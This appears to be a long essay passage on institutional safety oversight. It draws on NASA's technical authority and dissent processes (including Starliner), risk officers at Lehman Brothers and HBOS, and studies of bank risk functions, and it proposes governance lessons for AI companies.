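The board took the idea from the US Navy, which separates technical authority over its submarines and their reactors from program management. The Navy's nuclear program had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That record puts the accident rate below roughly one in 1,800 reactor-years at the 95 percent confidence level, which is much better evidence of safety than 24 safe shuttle flights. The record does not isolate the effect of technical authority, though, because the Navy also had very strict training and granted few waivers.

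The board's other example was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. In that program, 2.9 percent of launches failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. The board credited the independent checks with reducing engineering errors. But the Air Force and commercial customers may have used different rockets and probably had different budgets, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the checks.

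NASA adopted a modified version of the board's idea. Under NPR 7120.5F, the 2021 edition of its rules for managing spaceflight programs, the administrator delegates technical authority to the chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer. These three delegate it to staff at the field centers and in the programs, and the staff's funding does not come from the programs they check.

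Program managers still make the decisions and answer for them. If a decision leaves a risk to safety or to the mission's success, the relevant technical authorities must agree to it on its technical merits. If the risk is to people, they or someone acting on their behalf must also consent to it, and the manager must formally accept it. On a crewed flight, this gives the astronauts a say, which the Challenger and Columbia crews did not have about the O-rings or the foam.

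If a manager and a technical authority disagree, they take the dispute up both of their chains of command, if necessary as far as the administrator's office. They should normally settle it before the manager acts, but the manager may proceed at risk in the meantime, provided the next level of both chains knows. This gives the technical authority less power than the Columbia board wanted. Letting the manager proceed makes sense for a design choice that engineers can later reverse, but it would be a poor rule for a launch, which they cannot reverse.

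NASA also has a formal dissent process, which anyone on a team can use. A person who disagrees with a decision may support it anyway or ask higher management to review it. If they ask for a review, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, preferably in a joint document. A more senior manager then decides, and the dissenter can appeal further.

### Dissent on Starliner

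These arrangements faced a hard test with Boeing's Starliner capsule, which took off in June 2024 on its first flight with a crew. It carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams for a planned stay of eight to 14 days in space. As it approached the International Space Station, five thrusters failed and the crew could no longer fully control its movement. Four of the thrusters recovered, and Starliner docked. NASA and Boeing then spent much of the summer arguing over whether the capsule was safe enough to bring the two astronauts home.

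At the time, NASA officials described the argument as healthy. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* quotes Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, on the importance of "combating organizational silence". Officials said in August that nobody had formally dissented because there was not yet a decision to dissent from. Later that month, NASA's leaders decided unanimously to return the capsule empty. Steve Stich, who managed the commercial crew program, said the discussions had been tense but denied there had been yelling and screaming.

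The official investigation, which NASA published in February 2026, was much less flattering. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from engineers to senior managers. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that some of them said program staff and Boeing presented the data too optimistically, more like lobbyists than analysts. The investigators concluded that this discouraged dissent. One person compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill", and another did remember yelling in meetings.

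Some people also felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. This reversal, which Thiokol's engineers and the Columbia team had also faced, happened even though NASA had technical authorities and a formal dissent process.

Stich and the interviewees may not have been describing the same meetings. The journalist Joey Roulette quotes the investigators as saying that many of the contentious meetings took place early in the mission. It is also unclear how many of the 66 people shared each complaint. Still, one official told the investigators there was no clear path for resolving conflicts between the teams. If an experienced official thought so, NASA's written path was not working well.

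A formal dissent process doesn't start until somebody makes a decision, and by then the participants may have spent weeks arguing under the wrong burden of proof. Before that point, a person who objects to how managers are presenting the data has no decision to appeal. NASA could fix this by letting staff formally dispute the question a meeting is trying to answer. For example, they could ask a technical authority to rule that Boeing must make the case for safety.

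NASA's classification of the thruster failures also weakened the safety office. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* explains that declaring a mishap or a high-visibility close call soon after the docking would have put that office in charge of the investigation. NASA declared neither, and for a long time it was unclear who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide. The Columbia board had wanted a technical authority to make such classifications because a program has reasons to avoid them.

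NASA's final decision to leave the astronauts on the station was good. Another thruster failed as the empty capsule came home, and investigators found that a crew would have died if its only remaining backup had also failed. Officials had said after the landing that none of the problems would have prevented a safe return. Both statements can be true because the backup worked, but there was little margin for safety. NASA's decisions before the flight were much worse. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights, and NASA launched the astronauts without resolving the underlying heating problem.

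NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the agency's wish for two companies that could carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. The technical authorities' funding came from outside the program. This can protect staff from pressure by a program manager, but not from pressure to meet a goal the whole agency shares, and everybody at NASA had reason to want a second spacecraft.

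### Where to put the safety staff

NASA's history and the three lines model offer four main places to put safety staff.

| Arrangement | Source of funding | Power over a decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff inside the program | The program | Whatever its managers allow | Their jobs depend on the people they question |
| Separate safety office | Headquarters, at least on paper | Mostly advice, sometimes a required signature | Usually knows less than the program |
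| Technical authority | Headquarters | Concurrence, or control of requirements and waivers | Needs many experts and has a stake in its own standards |
| Internal audit | A budget that the board oversees | None over individual decisions | Often finds problems late |

Safety staff inside the program are still useful, although they are not an independent check. They hear about problems early and can help fix them, and the Columbia board thought the shuttle's safety practices on the shop floor were effective.

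A separate safety office is the most tempting choice because it is easy to announce. NASA's experience suggests examining the position of the people who do the office's daily work, not just its head. After 1986, NASA's safety chief reported to the top of the agency, but the safety staff at its centers depended on the programs for funding.

A technical authority seems best for a decision that is hard to reverse, because it can require evidence before anyone goes ahead. But the IIA's objection to safety staff making decisions about risk still applies, because an engineer who wrote a standard may be slow to admit that it is too weak. Somebody else should therefore audit the technical authority. Internal audit is better suited to that than to judging a launch. An auditor could have done little at 11 p.m. on the night before the Challenger launch, but one who had compared Marshall's mailing list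 with NASA's needs in 1984 could have discovered that the program's managers were not receiving the problem reports.

### The cost of distance

Moving safety staff out of a program protects their judgment, but they also stop learning what the program's staff learn every day. After a few years, they may know the rules well but have a poor grasp of the current technology.

NASA lost knowledge in this way when it handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor in 1996. It replaced much of its direct inspection with reviews of the contractor's work and cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half. After the foam hit Columbia, Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater. The debris was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater could reliably handle. The engineers had also only recently taken over the work from a more experienced team. NASA's staff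 did not know the model well enough to judge the result, and the safety staff did not check it independently.

Some of the same problems recurred with Starliner. According to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure*, investigators blamed a "hands-off contract approach" that limited what NASA knew about the capsule's development. They also blamed Boeing for poor systems engineering and the program for putting its contractors' success ahead of technical rigor. NASA knew too little about the hardware and was too attached to the program.

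Safety staff can be separate from operations and still understand them. The Navy's reactor program regularly moves key headquarters staff into field positions so that they stay familiar with operations. Rotation can weaken reviews, though, because a person who expects to work for a manager next year may go easy on that manager now. It would be safer to bring people in from the line for a few years and bar them from reviewing their own recent projects or returning straight to a team they have just judged. The Aerospace Corporation has a more expensive solution. It had about 2,200 technical staff in 2003 and has its own laboratories, so it can test a contractor's claims instead of just reading them.

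A safety function at an AI company probably needs something like both. Methods of training and testing models change within months, so an expert who stops doing technical work falls behind faster than a rocket engineer would. The function needs enough computing power to run its own experiments on the company's latest models, and it should not have to ask the research team for it. Otherwise it will have to base its arguments on the research team's analysis, as NASA's safety staff in 2003 based theirs on analysis by the people they were checking.

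### Two proposals for AI companies

Schuett proposed in 2023 that developers of the most advanced models have an internal audit function like the one in the three lines model. Its staff would assess whether the company's risk management works, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and be a contact for whistleblowers.

This proposal is modest, and much of its appeal is that companies already know how to do it. It would work well for questions with definite answers, such as whether the company ran the promised tests before release, whether the board received the unfavorable results, and how often managers granted themselves exceptions. An auditor can answer these without matching the expertise of the company's best AI researchers.

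Auditors would be less useful for deciding whether a new model is dangerous. Few have the necessary technical background, and an audit may not finish before the decision has to be made. A favorable audit could do harm if directors took it as proof that the models were safe, when it showed only that staff had followed the procedures. So an audit function should not replace a second line with the power to hold a training run or a release.

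A more ambitious idea is an internal body modeled on independent government agencies such as the US Federal Reserve. The Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the law lets the president remove them only for cause, and the Fed does not depend on Congress for its annual budget. These protections exist because politicians often want low interest rates before an election. An AI company has a similar problem when a competitor releases a better model and everyone starts to rush.

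The company's version might have five members with long, overlapping terms, a budget fixed several years ahead, and written grounds for dismissal. It would decide a short list of questions, such as whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether anyone may skip a required test. The Columbia board wanted much the same powers for a technical authority. The members would also need their own technical staff, paid from the same protected budget, or the company would repeat NASA's mistake of 1986.

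This arrangement is weaker in a company, which writes its own rules, than in a government agency, which gets its independence from a law. A board that can create a safety body by resolution can usually abolish it the same way, and is most likely to want to when the body is blocking something valuable. Writing the body into the corporate charter would help, because directors generally need shareholders' approval to change the charter, but shareholders may want a blocked release as much as the managers do. A waiting period would also help. If any change to the body's powers took effect only after six months, the company could not weaken the body in time to affect the decision at hand.

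## Giving the safety officer rank and access: banks before 2008

The risk staff at Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, had much of what NASA's safety staff lacked. About 450 risk professionals worked in a division separate from the traders. The chief risk officer sat on the committee that had to decide what to do when the bank exceeded its main risk limit. Lehman's managers described this system to regulators and credit rating agencies as a rigorous check, but they regularly overruled it. In September 2008, Lehman filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in history.

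A risk officer who hears about a deal after the chief executive has approved it gains little from having a separate department. The officer also needs enough rank to be heard before the decision, access to the people who make it, and risk limits that those people can't easily change.

### How a risk limit works

A chief risk officer adds up risks that nobody else sees together. A property desk and a corporate loan desk may each be careful and still leave the bank badly exposed to the same recession. The officer measures and limits the total risk, and challenges the largest deals. The officer relies mainly on limits, because a bank makes too many trades to argue about each one.

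Suppose a bank holds $2 billion of property loans and would lose 4 percent of them, or $80 million, in a bad year. Its limit for such losses is $100 million. It then makes another $750 million of similar loans, which adds $30 million to the potential loss and takes it to $110 million, $10 million over the limit. The bank can sell $250 million of loans, which brings the potential loss back to $100 million, or it can raise the limit to $120 million, which ends the breach but leaves the potential loss at $110 million.

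A bank can also end a breach of its limit in less visible ways. Lehman left new loans out of the total until its staff agreed on how to measure them. It also changed the formula behind the limit, so that a higher limit looked like the result of a calculation rather than a decision.

Raising a limit is sometimes reasonable, since a bank with twice as much capital can survive larger losses and a limit that never moved would eventually be useless. But if managers raise it whenever they reach it, the burden of proof shifts to the risk officer, as it did to Thiokol's engineers. The officer must then show that a particular deal will do serious harm, which is nearly impossible in a boom, when almost every deal is making money.

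### How Lehman raised its limits

Until 2006, Lehman mostly acquired mortgages and similar assets to package and sell on, which its staff called the "moving" business. That year its chief executive, Richard Fuld, and other senior managers decided to expand the "storage" business, which meant keeping more property, corporate loans and private investments on Lehman's own books. These assets could be very profitable but were hard to sell in a downturn.

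Lehman's main limit applied to a figure it called risk appetite, which its staff calculated every day by combining several kinds of risk. The limit represented how much the bank could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. An internal strategy presentation in 2006 projected that risk appetite would grow by 15 percent a year, but the first increase was 43 percent.

| Date of decision | Firm-wide limit | Circumstances |
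|---|---|---|
| For fiscal 2006 | $2.3 billion | Starting point |
| End of 2006 | $3.3 billion | The chief risk officer wanted $2.6 or $2.7 billion |
| September 7, 2007 | $3.5 billion | The bank was already over the old limit |
| January 14, 2008 | $4.0 billion | Managers backdated the increase to December 3, 2007 |

Madelyn Antoncic, Lehman's chief risk officer, argued against the size of the first increase in the limit and lost. Lehman also changed how it calculated the limit, which raised the new figure by several hundred million dollars. In late August 2007 she told colleagues that a further increase was still undecided because revenue might slow, but Lehman raised the limit about ten days later. For the last increase, the bank again changed its assumptions and used a revenue forecast that its own managers called very aggressive. Under the previous year's assumptions, the limit would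 have been about $2.5 billion instead of $4.0 billion.

Between November 2006 and August 2007, Lehman's core capital rose by 26 percent, while its holdings of hard-to-sell assets rose by 72 percent. By September 2007, its risk limit was 52 percent higher than in 2006.

Managers also stopped enforcing a limit on the size of single deals. Anton Valukas, the lawyer the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate the collapse, testified to the House Financial Services Committee (2010) that they did so in late 2006 because the limit had cost Lehman profitable business. Antoncic wanted to keep it, and so did Alex Kirk, although he ran the lending business it applied to and keeping it was against his short-term interest. Fuld and two other executives overruled them. Lehman committed roughly $10 billion more than the limit would have allowed across 24 of its largest loans to heavily indebted companies.

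Lehman had business reasons for this. It was smaller than its competitors, so its limit on single deals was lower and it had to turn down loans they could make. It had also gained ground in the downturn of 2001–2002 by expanding while others retreated. Valukas concluded that Lehman's executives had made poor decisions but had not been reckless enough to be legally liable. He also found that the board had supported the growth strategy. The people who overruled Antoncic were entitled to do so, which is why a risk officer's formal rights matter.

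### Archstone and the missing risks

In May 2007, Lehman agreed to join a roughly $22 billion purchase of Archstone, which owned more than 88,000 apartments. Lehman's share included $2.3 billion of "bridge equity", an ownership stake it hoped to sell to other investors within months. Its risk managers, including Antoncic, later said they had very little input into the decision. Two executive committees examined the deal repeatedly and made Lehman bring in a partner, but nobody systematically calculated how the deal would affect the bank's overall risk before Lehman committed.

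Lehman normally counted a deal toward its limit as soon as it made the commitment, but it left out the Archstone stake for almost three months. If it had counted the stake from the start, it would have been over its limit for much of the summer.

The delay was partly the risk department's fault. Its staff kept getting results they considered unreasonable and were waiting for a stable figure. Antoncic said she had not known about the omission and "hit the roof" when a subordinate told her. A better rule would have been to enter a deliberately high provisional figure and let the deal's supporters argue it down, because counting an unmeasured risk as zero rewards the people who propose the deals that are hardest to measure.

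The same problem affected Lehman's stress tests, which estimated its losses in a crisis. When Lehman introduced the tests in about 2005, it left out property and private investments because they did not trade freely and were a small part of its business, which was reasonable at the time. The bank kept leaving them out even as they became central to its strategy, although its internal auditors advised it in early 2007 to address the main risks in its portfolio. Until late 2007, it also omitted its commitments to make corporate loans, apparently by mistake.

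In 2008, risk staff ran experimental tests that included the property and private investments left out of the regular tests. One gave a potential loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from those investments. Another gave $13.4 billion, of which $10.9 billion came from them. The regular tests had therefore covered only about a fifth of the potential loss. The staff never showed these results to senior management.

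Lehman's directors also got an incomplete picture. On September 11, 2007, managers told the board's risk committee that the bank was within its risk limit. That was true of the August average, but by the day of the meeting Lehman was $97 million over. Before the full board met on October 15, Christopher O'Meara, the finance chief, had the limit removed from a chart that usually showed it beside the bank's risk. He said he preferred to explain the problem in person, and he did tell the directors that the bank was over the limit. But he gave them the previous month's average of $3.7 billion, when the figure for that day was $4.27 billion, 22 percent above the limit.

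Several directors later said they would have wanted to know more, but none said that it would have changed their minds, so better reports alone might have achieved little. Antoncic's lower limit probably would not have saved the bank either if managers had treated it like the higher one. Her argument in 2006 mattered less than the lack of any required response when the bank exceeded its limit.

### How Antoncic left

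On September 20, 2007, Lehman announced that O'Meara would replace Antoncic as head of risk on December 1. Press reports before the bankruptcy said that Lehman had removed her for opposing its buildup of risky investments. Valukas found no evidence linking her replacement to that summer's limit breaches or to what managers had told the board. Fuld may still have been tired of her objections more generally, but the popular story that Lehman fired its risk officer for being right is not well established. The evidence is much stronger that executives overruled her, and that Lehman committed to its riskiest property deal with little input from her staff.

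Michael Gelband's case is clearer. He ran the fixed income division, which handled bonds, loans and property, and had opposed several large corporate loans. Lehman replaced him in May 2007, partly because he was not expanding the business aggressively enough. Fuld regarded some of his concerns as a fight over profits, since Gelband's division carried the loans but received only half the income from them. Executives can always discount a warning from a manager who stands to gain from it. A risk officer has no such stake. Although that did not help Antoncic, it is a good argument for having a risk officer.

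Gelband's successor, Roger Nagioff, quickly came to the same view about the loans. He and Kirk moved cautiously because Kirk thought Gelband had lost his job partly because he opposed this business. Nagioff believed he would get only one chance to persuade Fuld. On May 31 he showed Fuld that Lehman could lose $3.2 billion on the loans in a crisis. Fuld was surprised and agreed to a plan to cut them. But Lehman did not stop new lending until August, and it committed another $25.4 billion in the meantime.

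Nagioff had a specific number, a private meeting with the chief executive and control of the division concerned. These advantages probably explain much of his success, though the worsening market must have helped. A risk officer needs at least the number and the private meeting. Lehman would have done better to give Fuld that number in 2006, when the bank could still have turned the loans down.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

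Paul Moore, a barrister and former partner at the accounting firm KPMG, joined the British lender HBOS in 2002 as head of group regulatory risk. In *Paul Moore's memo in full* (2009), which he sent to a parliamentary committee after the bank's collapse, he wrote that he oversaw its executives' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. He reported to the finance director, Mike Ellis.

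Moore says he warned that HBOS was "going too fast". *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower* summarizes his view that the bank's aggressive sales and lending were a serious risk to financial stability and to customers. He took research on this to the board and its audit committee, so he had access to the top of the bank. According to his account in The Herald, the chief executive, James Crosby, then personally fired him.

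Press accounts give different years for Moore's dismissal. *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations* and the article on Moore's warnings give 2005, while the Sunday Herald and the journalist Ian Fraser give 2004. Moore's memo says he held the job until 2005, but The Herald reports his claim that Crosby fired him in November 2004. The simplest explanation is that Crosby told him in November and his employment formally ended early the next year. Either way, Moore left at least three years before the bank failed.

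Crosby presented Moore's departure as a redundancy. Moore replied that this was impossible because the regulator required every bank to have someone in his role. But a bank can reorganize and give a required role to someone else. KPMG reviewed his allegations in April 2005, and its findings supported the bank. According to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*, KPMG found that HBOS had not removed him for being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions". Moore objected that KPMG was also the bank's auditor. This was a conflict of interest, because KPMG might have lost a valuable client if it had found against the chief executive. But the conflict doesn't prove that KPMG was wrong, and Moore had an obvious interest in a finding against the bank.

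The regulator's findings are more useful than either side's account of the dismissal, because they show that HBOS's risk function was too weak, whatever Crosby's reasons for removing Moore. According to Compliance Monitor, the FSA had known of weaknesses in HBOS's risk management since the end of 2002, and a review by another accounting firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers, confirmed them. In December 2004, within weeks of the date Moore gives for his dismissal, the FSA found that despite improvements the group risk function still lacked the necessary influence over the business.

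Moore, whose job was regulatory compliance, warned about HBOS's sales culture and how fast the bank was growing, but he does not seem to have identified the particular loans that caused it to fail. Its heaviest losses later came from corporate and overseas lending, much of it on property. His warning about growth applied to this lending too, because a bank determined to grow will tend to accept worse borrowers. The Independent quotes him blaming a strategy to "grow assets at all costs", but he said this in 2009, after the government had put £17 billion into the group that took HBOS over.

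Moore's warnings should still have prompted HBOS to look more closely at the rest of the bank. A risk officer often sees signs of a problem in one department before anyone finds the largest losses in another. If HBOS had checked whether its corporate lenders were under the same pressure to grow as its sales staff, it might have found the more dangerous problem there in time to fix it.

### Banks that reacted earlier

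Other banks managed the early part of the crisis better. Seven supervisory agencies from five countries studied eleven large banks and securities firms in late 2007. The cover letter to their report, the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), describes how the better firms differed from the worse ones without naming them.

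At the better firms, senior managers shared information across departments and assessed the firm's risks as a whole. They used several measures of the same risk, changed their assumptions quickly when conditions changed, and questioned the values their traders put on complex assets. Their treasury staff, who made sure the firm had enough cash, often worked closely with the risk staff. The worse firms had kept investments they did not understand. Some had also promised loans they expected to sell to other investors, and then could neither sell the loans nor cancel the promises.

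Lehman had this last problem. In July 2007, its treasury and lending staff set up a joint committee to monitor the bank's cash daily, after some of them began to fear that it could not fund everything it had promised. Ian Lowitt, a senior executive, wrote to O'Meara that this was why banks had limits on concentrated risks, adding, "Markets do seize up." By then, Lehman had been ignoring its limits on such risks for more than half a year.

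The supervisors' comparison is suggestive, but it can't show that good risk management caused the better results. The supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they judged the firms' practices, and this may have biased their judgment. They also looked at losses only up to the end of 2007. Lehman reported record profits of more than $4 billion for that fiscal year, so it would have looked like a success by this measure. Economists have since compared many more banks statistically, which gets around some of these problems.

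### How managers sideline a risk officer

A weak reporting line is the easiest problem to see. Moore reported to the finance director, one of the executives whose compliance Moore oversaw. At Lehman, O'Meara, the finance chief, presented the risk figures to the directors in the summer and fall of 2007. An insider can check who sets the risk officer's pay and whether the officer meets directors without other executives in the room. An insider can also compare the officer's draft reports with the versions that reach the board. If someone else has removed the risk limit from a chart, the officer does not really report to the board, even if the formal reporting line goes there.

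Exclusion from meetings is harder to spot because a busy company can easily excuse it by saying that the deal was confidential or there wasn't time. Steven Berkenfeld, who chaired the Lehman committee that assessed large loans, complained in March 2007 that colleagues brought him in at the very end and expected a decision in less than 48 hours. The best evidence is a record of when the business line started serious work on each major decision and when the risk officer first heard about it. At an AI company, safety staff could record how long before a training run or release they first saw the plans. If that time keeps shrinking, or they start learning of models from the launch announcement, they have lost their access even if they still have a seat on the committee.

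Insiders should check whether limits are enforced by looking at what happened after each breach. A log would show the date and size of the breach, who approved the response, and whether the company cut the risk or raised the limit. It should also include every change of method, with the result the old method would have given. Such a log would have shown Lehman's directors in January 2008 that their new $4.0 billion limit would have been about $2.5 billion under the method used a year earlier. AI companies set similar limits when they define danger thresholds for their models. A company might replace a test just after a model fails it, or redefine a threshold that a model is about to cross. There may be good reasons for either change, but the people who want to release the model shouldn't be the only ones to judge those reasons.

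Replacing an officer is the most visible way to sideline them, but the motive is usually the hardest to prove, because people change jobs for many reasons and companies rarely admit to firing someone for an inconvenient warning. Insiders can look at whether the departure followed a dispute and whether the successor comes from the side that won it. The behavior of the remaining staff may be more revealing. After Gelband left, two of Lehman's most senior managers thought its loans were dangerously large, and they spent weeks working out how to say so safely. Legal protection might have helped Moore, but it would have done little to reduce that kind of fear. Anyone considering a safety job should ask the company what happened to the last person who opposed something the chief executive wanted, and ask that person too.

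## Checking whether a stronger risk officer lowers risk

Lehman and HBOS sidelined their risk staff and then failed, but two failures can't show that stronger risk officers make banks safer. Nobody investigates a bank whose risk officer prevented a disaster, so the famous cases are mostly failures. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing dozens of banks over many years, mostly in the United States, where listed banks must publish a good deal about their executives and directors.

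Banks with powerful risk officers and active boards did somewhat better in the 2007–2008 financial crisis. But merely appointing a risk officer seems to have done little, and may even have encouraged some banks to take more risk.

### Scoring 72 banks

In their 2013 article *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 bank holding companies, which are companies that own American banks. Together, the 72 held 78 percent of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, the researchers recorded six facts about each company, mostly from its public filings.

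| Component | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Officer present | Whether the bank had a chief risk officer or an equivalent | 80.6% |
| Executive rank | Whether that person was an executive officer | 40.2% |
| Top-five pay | Whether that person was among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| Relative pay | The officer's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
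| Committee experience | Whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance | 30.7% |
| Committee activity | Whether that committee met more often than the average one that year | 43.9% |

The officer was therefore among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of cases, though the study's own year-by-year figures imply about 28 percent. Companies disclose pay only for their top five, so when the officer was not among them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the officer earned slightly less than the fifth-highest salary. This overstates the relative pay of weak officers, so it probably makes the index look less useful than it is.

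Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six components into one score by principal component analysis. This method puts the components on a common scale and finds the weights that make the weighted sum vary as much as possible from bank to bank. Components that tend to rise and fall together get the most weight. They recalculated the weights each year and did not have to guess which component was most important. But because the weights depend only on how the components vary together, they don't measure how well any component reduces risk.

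The share of the banks with a chief risk officer rose from 40 percent in 1994 to 96 percent in 2006 and 100 percent in 2008. Having an officer could therefore hardly distinguish safe banks from unsafe ones in 2006, and could not do so at all in 2008. The banks still differed in the officer's rank and pay and in how attentive the directors were. If every AI company appoints a head of safety, having one will not distinguish the safe companies from the unsafe ones either.

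The 100 percent figure depends on a generous definition, because Ellul and Yerramilli also counted chief credit, lending or compliance officers if their job covered the whole company. American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* found that 19 of the 25 largest banks had a chief risk officer just before the crisis, while the other six had a chief credit officer.

The scores for 2005–2006 averaged about 0.67. Wells Fargo had the highest, at 1.27, and JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18. Citigroup, which later needed a government rescue, scored 0.48. Corus Bankshares had the lowest score, 0.14, and its bank failed in 2009. But Wachovia scored an above-average 0.83 and still had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008, so the score doesn't reliably predict how a single bank will fare.

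### Measuring tail risk

Ellul and Yerramilli mainly wanted to know whether a high score went with low tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses. They measured it with share prices. For each bank and year, they took the worst 5 percent of daily returns, averaged them and dropped the minus sign:

tail risk = −(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

Here *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the returns on the *n* worst days. A year has about 250 trading days, so *n* is about 12. Suppose a bank's shares returned −9, −7, −6, −5, −5, −4, −4, −4, −3, −3, −3 and −3 percent on its 12 worst days. These add up to −56 percent, for an average of −4.7 percent. The bank's tail risk is therefore 4.7 percent, which is also the average in the study. Returns on the other 238 days don't affect the result.

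The measure is easy to calculate for any listed company, but it only captures risks that investors have noticed. A bank can accumulate bad property loans for years while its share price stays steady. The crisis years are therefore the best test, because many hidden risks came to light then.

### How large the effects were

The study compares each bank's tail risk with its score from before the crisis or from the previous year, after adjusting for size, profits, bad loans and other characteristics. Without these adjustments, tail risk and the previous year's score are almost uncorrelated over the whole period. One standard deviation of the score is 0.28, about the gap between the scores of Bank of America and SunTrust, a large regional bank.

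| Comparison | Tail risk at a bank scoring one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| Between banks, 2007–2008 | 10.64% lower |
| Between banks, 1995–2010 | 5.4% lower |
| Within the same bank over time, 1995–2010 | 13.2% lower |

These are percentages of the tail risk, not percentage points. For the bank in the example, the average loss on bad days would fall from 4.7 percent to 4.4 percent on the middle estimate, or to 4.1 percent on the last one. This reduction is useful, but it would not make a reckless bank safe.

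Banks with higher scores also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in the crisis. A score one standard deviation higher went with a return on assets 89 percent above the average, a large figure mainly because average profits were so low in those years. Ellul and Yerramilli urge great caution about the size of the crisis effects. In normal years they found no link between the score and share returns, so shareholders may see a strong risk officer only as an expense until a crisis comes.

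The risk officer may not explain most of the reduction in risk. When Ellul and Yerramilli split the index, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with the two measures of the board's risk committee, while the officer's relative pay was associated mainly with higher profits. Over the longer period, neither part was clearly linked to tail risk within the same bank. The study therefore supports strong oversight as a package more than it supports paying a risk officer more.

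### Cautious banks and strong officers

A bank with cautious owners may make safer loans and also give its risk officer a high rank. In that case the officer's rank would be correlated with low risk without causing it, and a reckless bank that copied the arrangement would be no safer. Conversely, a bank that plans to take more risk may hire a stronger officer to manage it, which would make strong officers look less effective than they are.

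Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks with the worst losses in 1998, the year of Russia's financial crisis, had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that banks have lasting habits and that some learn little from a bad year.

Comparing the same bank before and after its score rises accounts for lasting habits, because a permanently cautious bank is cautious in both periods. It doesn't account for a change in the bank's attitude to risk. For example, a new chief executive might sell risky loans and promote the risk officer in the same year, and the data would show lower risk after the promotion even if the promotion didn't cause it.

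To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the risk function but should not affect the bank's risk in any other way. They chose how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. Banks tend to follow their peers, so this predicts a bank's own score, but its peers' reforms should not directly change its losses years later. A high score was still linked to low tail risk. However, banks of similar size also face similar laws and opportunities, which weakens the test. In 1999, for example, Congress relaxed limits on combining banking with other financial business, which could have affected both the reforms and the later risks of the largest banks.

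The *Internet Appendix* to the article (2012) reveals a less noticed problem. Ellul and Yerramilli repeated their tests with an index whose weights stayed the same every year, and with one that had a seventh component. The comparisons between banks held up, but the estimates within the same bank, though still pointing toward lower risk, were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The 13.2 percent figure, the largest and in some ways the most convincing of the long-run results, depends on how one builds the index.

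Banks with stronger risk functions probably had lower tail risk. It is still unclear whether strengthening the risk function at a bank that didn't want to change would lower its tail risk.

### Reporting to the board

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied whom the risk officer reported to. They had basic data on 372 American banks and detailed data on 85 of the larger ones, whose shares lost 26 percent on average between July 2007 and December 2008.

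After adjusting for other differences, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than the rest. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. Aebi and colleagues attribute this to a conflict of interest, since a chief executive who wants growth may give too little attention to an officer who wants to limit it. They recommend putting the two executives at the same level, ideally with both reporting to the board.

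These effects are very large, but only seven of the 85 banks had an officer who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks in either group could account for much of the gap. The study also measures shareholders' returns rather than risk. It has the same problem establishing cause, because a board that asks to hear from the risk officer directly is probably more attentive in other ways.

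Whether the risk officer sat on the bank's executive board made no clear difference to returns. In the basic model for the 85 banks, having a separate risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, and each meeting it held per year with returns about 5 points higher. A committee therefore had to meet six or seven times a year for the two associations to cancel out, but the average one met only about four times. That threshold shouldn't be taken literally, since calling extra meetings won't rescue a bank. The pattern does fit Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that active committees were associated with better results in the crisis.

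### Risk officers who promoted risk

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin studied banks' use of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency. According to the University of Toronto's account of their work, they followed the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest types, including swaps and credit derivatives, but not more likely to use older and safer types, such as futures.

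Pernell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that risk managers had changed their idea of the job. They gained influence in the turbulent 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few people worried about disasters. To show they were still valuable, they began to promise higher profits for a given amount of risk. A bank that stayed well below its risk limit now seemed to be wasting an opportunity. In the American Sociological Association's summary, Pernell describes the view that a margin for error "didn't serve shareholders".

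The other explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. Once a bank had appointed a senior risk officer, other managers could assume that someone else was handling risk, and they checked their own decisions less.

A bank planning to trade more derivatives has good reason to hire a risk officer first, so the hiring may not have caused the trading. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks with large derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk functions, which fits this explanation. Derivatives can also reduce risk, as when a bank buys protection against a borrower's default, so large holdings don't prove that a bank was in danger. Pernell notes that many Canadian banks appointed risk officers before the crisis without getting into nearly as much trouble.

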